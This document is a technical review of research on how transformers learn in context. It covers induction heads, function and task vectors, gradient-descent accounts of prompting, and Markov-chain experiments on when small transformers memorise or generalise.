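In these experiments, the inner process only reduces the error of its predictions about the current sequence, which is also what the outer training rewards. The word "optimiser" may be misleading if it suggests a system with goals of its own.

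### Do language models learn this way from text?

Dai and colleagues (2023) concluded from experiments on language tasks that language models given examples in the prompt behave much like models fine-tuned (trained further with gradient descent) on those examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) disagreed in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointing out that the regression experiments trained transformers on prompts with a fixed format from a single family of tasks. Language models learn from ordinary text, so the regression results don't automatically apply to them.

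They also objected that the hand-built weights don't resemble those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is fairly weak, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and a network that represented its inputs in different coordinates could do the same calculation with few or no zeros.

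Their argument from order is stronger. Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues presented eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, LLaMA's predictions changed considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that do depend on order. So LLaMA doesn't carry out exact gradient descent on an unordered set of examples. It could still carry out a distorted version, since much of a language model's sensitivity to order in the coin-toss experiments came from the way it represents position.

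Shen and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning directly. They gave LLaMA up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the ten most probable next words or word pieces. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and 512 examples raised it to only 69%. Prompting usually did better than fine-tuning with the same few examples, which suggests that examples in the prompt help the model identify a task it has already learned.

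These results count against the view that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are less informative about whether the network runs gradient descent on a small model within its own activity. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, but acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of LLaMA for such a model. On this evidence, nobody has shown that language models learn from text in their prompts by gradient descent, but a limited form of the idea remains possible.

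Text also differs from the regression prompts in that the useful information can be anywhere, whereas each regression answer depends on the inputs just before it. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied sequences in which each symbol depends on one of several earlier positions. The probability that each position is the relevant one varies between sequences, so the transformer has to estimate these probabilities from the context. The rule that links a symbol to the relevant earlier one stays the same throughout training, so the transformer can store it in its weights.

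Suppose the candidates are the previous symbol and the one before that. If the rule gives the next symbol a probability of 0.6 when the previous symbol is the relevant one and 0.2 when the earlier symbol is, the previous symbol gets 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the credit. D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer whose first layer assigns this credit at every position. The second layer averages each candidate's credit over the sequence. The third turns the averages into shares that sum to one and uses them to predict the next symbol.

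They proved that this calculation is exactly one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that suits shares because it updates them by multiplying instead of adding. It also approximates the Bayesian solution, which has no simple formula here. Three-layer transformers trained from random weights had attention patterns and predictions similar to the construction's, and deeper ones did about as well as several steps of mirror descent. Unlike the linear-attention constructions, this one uses softmax, which produces shares. It is still far from a language model, because it leaves out the layers that normally sit between attention layers and because real text has no single fixed rule linking one word to another.

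### From some linear functions to all of them

A transformer that runs a general method such as least squares should be able to learn any linear function, including kinds it never met in training. Whether a transformer learns to do this depends on its training functions. If there are only a few, it can do well by identifying which one produced the examples. Suppose training included only the coefficients 1 and 4. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a predictor that had memorised those coefficients would choose 1, the closer fit, and predict 3 instead of 6 for an input of 3.

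Exact Bayesian inference acts as a memorising predictor for any finite set of training functions, however large. Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that transformers behaved this way only below a certain number of training functions. Above that number, they also learned new functions from the same distribution. This agrees with earlier work by Garg and colleagues, whose transformers began to learn new functions when trained on about 1,000 functions and were close to full accuracy with 10,000.

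Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, asked what happens when the training functions are numerous but all lie in one part of the space. They used functions of ten inputs and treated the ten coefficients as an arrow of length 1. In training, they used only arrows within a certain angle of one fixed direction, which form a cone. They trained 12 transformers, with this angle ranging from 15° to 180° (which includes every direction), and tested each on arrows in all directions.

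When the cone's half-angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new functions inside the cone but worse on those outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did well on functions in every direction, even opposite the centre of the cone. When the researchers added noise to the answers, this threshold rose to about 135°.

Fewer directions were new to these transformers than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are close to perpendicular to any given one, so a cone with a half-angle of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and one of 135° contains more than 99%. Still, generalisation was incomplete with a half-angle of 105°, which covers about 78% of directions.

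The exact Bayesian solution for the cone can't generalise this way, because its prior rules out every direction outside the cone, just as the two-coin learner's prior ruled out a bias of 0.6. Its estimate is always an average of directions inside the cone. If the hidden arrow points directly opposite the centre of a 120° cone, the nearest direction inside is 60° away from it. Predicting with that direction gives an average squared error of 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1, the same as always answering 0. Averaging several directions can bring the estimate closer to the hidden arrow, but the estimate can never reach it.

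The transformers generalised because they did not learn this solution. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on narrow cones did better than least squares when the prompt contained few examples, because knowing the cone made up for missing data. Those trained on wide cones performed much like least squares, probably because learning the edge of a wide cone hardly improves predictions during training. It is not known which prior, if any, would produce the transformers' behaviour.

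The width of the cone and the number of training functions both matter. In a further experiment with between 4 and 2,048 functions, transformers trained on too few functions failed on new ones even inside the cone. Those trained on more functions from a narrow cone succeeded only inside it, and only those trained on many functions from a wide cone succeeded everywhere. Transformers also sometimes lose an ability to learn in context if training continues for long enough.

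### Unfamiliar inputs and functions

The transformer in the 2022 experiments was more sensitive to the scale of the inputs than to the scale of the hidden coefficients. Tripling the coefficients raised its error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to only 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same weakness. In the one-step formula, tripling the coefficient triples both the right answer and the prediction. Tripling the inputs also triples the right answer, but it multiplies the prediction by 27, because the formula multiplies three quantities that have each tripled.

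When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer did about as well as least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. It struggled because it hadn't been trained on such inputs; a transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on them handled them well. A transformer trained on exact answers also had trouble with noisy ones. Its errors were especially large with about 20 examples, as they are for least squares, because 20 coefficients can fit the noise in that many examples perfectly. Akyürek and colleagues trained their transformers with noise, and these learned to account for it.

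A change in the family of functions can be harder still. Garg and colleagues trained one transformer on functions computed by small neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. Small neural networks can represent linear functions exactly, so the transformer was being tested on unusual members of the family it had trained on. Curves, however, are outside the family for a learner that has only acquired least squares for linear functions. If it receives the squares (1, 1) and (2, 4) and then the query 3, it finds the coefficient (1 × 1 + 2 × 4)/5 = 1.8 and answers 5.4 instead of 9. More examples would change the coefficient, but the learner would still be fitting a straight line.

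## The attention heads behind in-context learning in language models

Researchers looking for the attention heads that make in-context learning possible in language models have concentrated on two kinds. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word). Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in the prompt illustrate.

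### How an induction head works

Suppose a passage contains the token A followed by B, and later A again. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer. The two can work together because every layer adds its results to a list of numbers that the transformer keeps at each position, and later layers can use that list.

1. The earlier head attends from each position to the one just before it. At B's position, it adds a record that the previous token was A.
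2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token and compares it with keys made from those records. B's position matches best, because the token before it was A.
3. The value at B's position represents B. The induction head copies it to the current position, which raises the probability of B.

This works for any A and B, because the head compares tokens instead of using a stored table of common pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once a model has formed induction heads, it is better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name returns, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

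### Strong evidence in small models, weaker evidence in large ones

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, measuring in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near its start. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the abrupt improvement, as we would expect if the improvement depends on two heads in different layers.

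Two further experiments tested whether the heads cause the improvement. In one, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which does the earlier head's job. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models began to do so sooner. In the other, they removed heads from trained models and found that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in small transformers made only of attention layers.

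The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly about timing, and it comes from only about 15 snapshots of each training run. They acknowledge that the models might have learned to combine layers in general at that point in training, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

In a model with 13 billion weights, they also found induction heads that did more than copy. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so the same mechanism may be able to match meanings as well as exact tokens. We can't tell from a few such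 heads how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of removing induction heads from models somewhat larger than the small ones of 2022. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

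### Moving a task from one prompt to another

If a prompt contains "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should answer "dirty". Simple copying can't produce this answer because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that carry a representation of the task itself.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" averaged each attention head's output at the end of many prompts for one task. It then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer illustrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried useful information about the task. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the paper kept the ten with the largest effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads'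 average outputs for that task.

Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task on other prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding antonyms and naming capitals, for questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
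|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a calculation that later layers carry out.

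Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found something similar without singling out heads. They gave the model examples followed by a dummy question and copied the whole activation vector at the last position in a middle layer. They then inserted this vector while the model processed a prompt containing only the real question. The model reached about 80–90% of its accuracy with the examples. Without the examples or the vector, its accuracy was only 10–20%.

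They also tested prompts whose examples called for a different task from the vector's. When the examples showed verbs being put into the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. All these tasks were simple and had single-token answers, and the experiments did not show how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that it is a weighted sum of the examples.

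The vectors are less general than these results suggest. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) took antonym vectors from prompts in different formats and added them to Llama 3.1's activations as it was about to respond to the word "salty". A vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The function vector therefore represents the form of the answer as well as the task. Todd and colleagues' vectors transferred well between prompts, but those prompts all called for a freely written answer.

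Opiełka and colleagues found other heads that represent "antonym" in much the same way in every format. In all four models they studied, the top five of these heads did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads. Vectors from the newly found heads favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from, but had little effect on prompts without examples.

Where in the prompt a vector comes from also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tended to work only if they came from the colon just before an answer. In Google's Gemma 3, the researchers could not get them to work on prompts without examples.

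### Which heads matter more

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. These 12 models have between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and another 19 to test few-shot learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples. Each test prompt had ten examples.

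In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Simply removing induction heads would therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, and varied the share of heads removed from 1% to 20%. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

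The result was reversed on the 2022 measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least 345 million weights, induction heads had the larger effect, though the gap shrank in bigger models. A model can get better at predicting a long passage because names and phrases recur, without getting better at new tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement with the earlier work comes from calling both abilities "in-context learning".

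The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and then lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may help models develop function-vector heads. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

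Removing a whole group of heads can also hide what its members do. Wang (2026, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*) gave three Pythia models four examples of an arbitrary rule, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In one case, removing either group considerably changed the model's preference for the right answer, but removing both barely changed it.

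Removing only the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the models could barely do these tasks. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, and if the numbers and rules were drawn evenly, a model that always answered B would be right about 61% of the time. The heads' roles also depended on the task. One group suppressed right answers under one rule but supported them in an antonym task.

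### Why ordinary text produces the ability

Developers don't train language models on tasks drawn one by one, so some property of text must encourage in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for that property using images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled characters, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights.

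In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also find the answer in the context. Words cluster this way in real text, since a rare name is likely to recur soon after its first mention. To test in-context learning, they used characters the network had never seen and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence.

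More bursty sequences in training led to more in-context learning and less memorising. Training on more kinds of character, up to 12,800, had the same effect. Each kind then appeared less often, but that doesn't fully explain the weaker memorising. After seeing each character the same number of times, a network trained on 1,600 kinds had still memorised less than one trained on fewer. In-context learning also increased when a character could have different labels in different sequences, much as a word can have several meanings. Some networks learned in context early in training and later relied on memory.

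The two abilities competed until the researchers made some characters much more common than others. They set the probability of the character ranked $r$ in frequency to be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only in context. With a large $\alpha$, a few characters dominate, and the network relied on memory. At $\alpha = 1$, where the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common, the network memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this distribution.

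The training data alone was not enough to produce in-context learning. Chan and colleagues trained ungated recurrent networks and LSTMs of the same size on the same sequences, trying many training settings, and none learned in context better than chance. These networks were also worse than the transformer at memorising, so a bias towards memorisation does not explain their failure.

Recurrent networks can still learn in context, as the LSTM of 2001 did. In its training data, the same input had different answers in different sequences, so the LSTM had to use the context. The 2022 result concerns data that allow in-context learning without requiring it. Researchers know less about the mechanism in other architectures. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), researchers had until then found function vectors only in transformers, not in newer designs such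 as Mamba, a language model that carries a state from step to step.

### When induction heads form and what they compute

Researchers have recently tried to explain why induction heads appear so suddenly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They found that the training time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, and that changes along only three directions in the space of the network's weights accounted for the head's formation.

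Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, asked instead how much training data the earlier head, which records the previous token, needs. In their theory, a pattern that spreads attention evenly over the context competes with one that concentrates it on the previous position. With softmax attention, the second pattern abruptly becomes the better one once there is enough data, at about 300 training sequences in their example. The loss also dropped suddenly in networks that they trained in the usual way. With linear attention, the previous-token pattern developed gradually.

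D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction head can copy from partial matches as well as exact ones, giving the partial matches less weight. They studied small transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the last few. Long exact matches are rare in these sequences, so a predictor that uses only those matches has little evidence.

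For example, suppose each matching token multiplies the weight by 10, and only the last two tokens count. That pair appeared once before, followed by C. The last token also appeared five times after a different token, followed by D each time. The exact match gives C a weight of 10 × 10 = 100, and the partial matches give D a weight of 5 × 10 = 50. If we ignore positions with no match, the forecast is 67% for C and 33% for D. Counting only exact matches would give C 100%, based on a single case.

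Attention to a marker at the start of the text can also help by adding a fixed amount to the count of every possible next token, much as the ideal learner adds one to its counts of heads and tails when all coin biases are equally likely. Trained transformers had the attention patterns that the theory predicted.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

These results do not settle whether a language model learns a task from the examples or uses them to identify one it learned in training. To investigate this, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the example labels in classification and multiple-choice prompts with random ones, and accuracy often fell only slightly. Similarly, in the table of function-vector results, GPT-J was right 39.1% of the time with shuffled answers in its examples, compared with 5.5% without examples. The shuffled examples still showed what kind of answer to give,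 and the model could supply much of the rest from what it had learned in training.

Flipped labels are a harder test. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and vice versa, a model that only recognises the task will give the usual labels, which are wrong under the prompt's rule. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that small language models largely ignored flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. So the large models were using the pairing of texts and labels, at least when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

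In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads behind task recognition and task learning in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models, using seven classification datasets. They classed heads as recognition heads if their output pointed towards the set of possible labels, and as learning heads if it favoured the right label over the others. When they removed the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

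When Yang and colleagues then scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no rule to learn, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads still greatly harmed performance. When they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with 0 and 1, the pattern reversed. They take these results as evidence that the two sets of heads work independently. The reversal also suggests that the recognition heads are tied to the original label words, since a general label detector would have been needed for 0 and 1 as well.

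Induction heads overlapped strongly with the recognition heads, and removing the induction heads also greatly reduced performance. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result, but in classification the right answer is always a label already in the prompt, where a copying head can find it. Because of the overlap, removing the induction heads also removed many recognition heads.

The handwriting experiments are clearer evidence of learning because the characters were new and their labels were random, so the networks had no earlier pairing to recall. But those networks were small transformers trained on images. A language model can use both recall and learning on a familiar task, and we can't tell from a high score how much each contributed.

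### When earlier examples get in the way

Examples can also worsen a model's predictions if they stay in the prompt after the task has changed. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, measured this with small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. Each training sequence came from a single function. In the tests, the transformer was given up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and had to predict another value of the quadratic function.

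Without linear examples, three or more quadratic ones were enough to bring the error close to zero in most cases. The error was larger when more linear examples came first. Additional quadratic examples reduced it, but each helped less than the one before. The same happened when the order was reversed.

Recovery depended on the order of training. Transformers trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratics recovered fastest when the prompt switched to a quadratic function. Those trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. The first group's advantage may partly be a bias towards the functions it trained on last, because it did much worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear.

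Language models can also suffer from interference. Rød and colleagues cite an experiment by Coleman and colleagues (2023) in which Vicuna-13B, a chat model, answered questions about short stories. It got every answer right when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when one prompt contained eight stories. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but deleting the oldest ones did.

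The interference in the function experiments is what we would expect from the training data. No training sequence switched function, so learning to disregard old examples would not have helped the transformers in training. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins that changed without warning, and those networks did learn to discount old tosses. Rød and colleagues deliberately left switches out of training to see how the transformers would handle something new, so they did not test whether training with switches would reduce the interference.

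## Transformers trained on Markov chains, and when they memorise or generalise

It is hard to tell whether a language model has recognised a familiar task or learned a new one, partly because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in its training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer on a fixed list of Markov chains and testing it on chains that aren't on the list.

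A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A table of these transition probabilities defines the chain. Here are two chains that move between the states A and B:

| Current state | Chain 1: next is A | Chain 1: next is B | Chain 2: next is A | Chain 2: next is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

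Chain 1 mostly repeats its current state, and chain 2 mostly switches. Both spend half their time in each state in the long run, so telling which chain produced a sequence requires looking at its transitions, not just its numbers of As and Bs.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, introduced a task in which a transformer learns to predict a fixed set of Markov chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, then traced the mechanisms inside the network. Their chains had ten states. For each state, they drew the probabilities of the next state at random, with all possible sets of ten probabilities equally likely. They generated $K$ chains this way before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence was a new run of 256 states from one of the $K$ chains,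 so the transformer was trained on the same chains repeatedly but almost never on the same sequence.

The transformer had two layers, each with an attention head and a feedforward block (a small network that processes each position separately). The researchers tested it on new sequences from the $K$ training chains and on sequences from newly drawn chains.

### Four strategies

A transformer can approach this task in four ways. It can memorise the training chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can generalise by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or the transitions between neighbouring states.

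The table shows what each strategy would forecast if the two chains above were the whole training set. The last column is for a long sequence from a new chain that switches state 60% of the time. The generalising strategies add one to every count, as the ideal learner does for coins with evenly spread biases.

| Strategy | Method | Forecast of B after ABABABA | Forecast of B after A, new chain |
|---|---|---|---|
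| Generalise, frequencies | Count the states so far | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Generalise, transitions | Count what followed the current state | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Memorise, frequencies | Identify the chain from state counts, then use its table | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Memorise, transitions | Identify the chain from transitions, then use its table | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On a familiar chain, memorising transitions is the best strategy. After six switches in a row, the sequence almost certainly comes from chain 2, so the right forecast for another switch is 0.90. Counting transitions gives a lower forecast because it relies on only three cases of A followed by B. On the new chain, memorising does badly. Switches outnumber repeats, so the memoriser's probability for chain 2 approaches 1, and it forecasts 0.90 when the right answer is 0.60. The two-coin learner made the same error with a coin of bias 0.6.

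In this example, state frequencies give the memoriser no information. The ten-state chains in the experiments visit some states more often than others, so their state frequencies are informative, though less so than their transitions.

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a transformer's strategy. They shuffled the states in a sequence, which changes the transformer's forecasts only if those forecasts depend on transitions. They also gave it sequences from a new chain and checked whether its forecasts were closer to the tables of the training chains than to a fresh set of random tables, as they would be if it had memorised the training chains. Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer's forecasts directly with those of the four ideal strategies.

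Both groups found that a transformer's strategy depends on the number of training chains and on how long it trains. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, nearly all transformers began by counting single states. Those trained on few chains moved on to memorising, first from frequencies and then gradually from transitions. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to generalising from transitions. Those trained on an intermediate number made the same switch but later drifted into memorising.

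### A circuit for counting and a circuit for recall

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on each connection between parts of the network with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the forecasts changed. Networks restricted to slightly modified versions of these circuits kept much of their performance, so the circuits account for most but not all of the behaviour.

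The circuit that generalises from transitions is an induction head, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. It spreads its attention over all those occurrences, so it retrieves an average of the states that followed them. If the current state is A, and B followed 12 of its 20 earlier occurrences, B makes up about 60% of the head's output.

The circuit that memorises from transitions also starts by collecting the previous state at each position, but continues differently:

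1. The first feedforward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers.
2. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these lists.
3. The second feedforward block combines the average with the current state and produces the forecast.

If $e$ stands for the first step, $d$ for the last and $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the states so far, then

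$$c = \frac{e(s_0, s_1) + e(s_1, s_2) + \dots + e(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{forecast} = d(s_n, c)$$

The average $c$ is a code for the chain, and the weights store the transition probabilities for each code. Gibson and colleagues call $c$ a task vector and the circuit a task recognition head.

The feedforward block in step 1 is essential because it lets the code for a pair of states be more than one list of numbers for the first state added to another for the second. If the network only added these lists, the sequences ABABAB and AAABBB would get the same code, because in both, A comes first in three pairs and second in two, and B comes first in two and second in three. Yet ABABAB switches state at every step, while AAABBB switches only once.

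The best evidence for this circuit comes from an intervention. When the researchers took the code from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted from the first chain's transition table. Codes from different chains overlapped early in training but later formed separate clusters. Simple decoders recovered the probability of each training chain from the code better than they recovered the transition counts, which fits a circuit that identifies chains instead of estimating them.

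In earlier work on language models, researchers moved a task from one prompt to another by copying a vector, but they didn't show how the model builds that vector. Gibson and colleagues' circuit builds such a vector by averaging small pieces of evidence. This doesn't show whether language models use the same method.

The same circuit can also generalise. In a simplified version, the researchers gave the code about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the transition probabilities of a ten-state chain. When trained on enough chains, this network did about as well on new chains as the ideal strategy of counting transitions, although it had no induction head. With few chains, it memorised them despite having room for the full table, so the circuit's structure doesn't determine whether it memorises.

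### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains, with different causes.

| Training chains | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises and never forms an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises, then memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalises and is expected to go on doing so |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are. Memorising takes longer with more chains, and each chain also supplies a smaller share of the training sequences. Above about 94 chains, the induction head forms first.

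A small lead can decide the outcome. Suppose the network's forecast is a mixture of the forecasts of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The training signal that reaches circuit $b$ is proportional to $1-\vartheta$, so once $\vartheta$ is 0.9, circuit $b$ receives only a tenth of it. Circuit $b$ can then fall behind even if it would eventually have predicted better.

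This explains why transformers that differ only in their random starting weights can end up differently after training on the same chains. The researchers trained 64 such transformers on one set of 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Two experiments tested the explanation. In one, the researchers slowed the training of attention to the previous state, which the induction head depends on, without changing what the network could represent. The threshold roughly doubled, which a limit on the network's capacity would not explain. In the other, they sped up memorising by giving the second feedforward block the identity of the current chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

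The induction head forms so abruptly because its two parts, attention to the previous state and a way to match the current state against it, are of little use separately. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer and found that slight regularities in the data help both parts develop. For instance, a random ten-state chain has a 10.8% chance on average of being in the same state two steps later, instead of 10%, which encourages attention to the previous state. As their theory predicted, removing this regularity made that attention grow with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it.

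The idea of a race came from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024). Their transformer had to give an item's label, which it could either memorise or copy from a matching example in the context. It memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and used the context when there were far more. Their analysis treats the two abilities as nearly independent circuits that compete only because each leaves less error for the other to learn from. If the feedforward network has already memorised every label, no error remains to train the attention head.

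### When the network runs out of room

A transformer that starts by generalising can still lower its training loss by memorising, as long as it has room for the chains. To find the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured how long each transformer took, after it began to generalise, to get a lower training loss than the ideal generalising strategy. It can do this only by memorising. The delay grew roughly as

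$$\frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2}$$

where $K_2^*$ is the threshold. Each time the remaining distance to the threshold halves, the delay roughly quadruples. The best fit put $K_2^*$ at about 7,000 chains, while a separate estimate, based on the share of chains each network had memorised, suggested about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations. A transformer that hasn't memorised its chains by the end of an experiment might still do so later.

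In the stripped-down network, lengthening the code raised the number of chains it could memorise roughly exponentially, and removing one hidden layer from the final feedforward block cut that number to about a tenth. Adding a layer to the block that encodes the pairs made almost no difference, so identifying the chain seems to be easier than retrieving its probabilities. These results support a limit on capacity, although the researchers offer it only as the likely cause in the full transformer.

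Earlier studies disagreed about whether speed or capacity determines when transformers generalise. Both explanations can be right because there are two thresholds. Experiments that stop early are more likely to show the effect of speed, and only long experiments can show the capacity limit.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already shown that a transformer can lose its ability to learn in context while its training loss keeps falling. They returned to experiments with handwritten characters, in which a network could either memorise a character's label or find it in the context, and trained for up to 50 million steps instead of the original 500,000. The ability to use new labels rose and then declined, even though the context of every training sequence contained the answer.

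Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Using more kinds of character delayed it, as did making some characters much more common than others. A penalty on large weights worked best, stopping the decline for as long as the researchers trained the models.

Nguyen and Reddy, by contrast, produced the decline with such a penalty, because they penalised the attention head more heavily than the feedforward network, where the labels were stored. Singh and colleagues found that a penalty on attention weights alone did not prevent the decline, but that penalising the feedforward layers or the part that encodes the images helped. Penalising the weights that store memories favours the use of context, while penalising attention discourages it.

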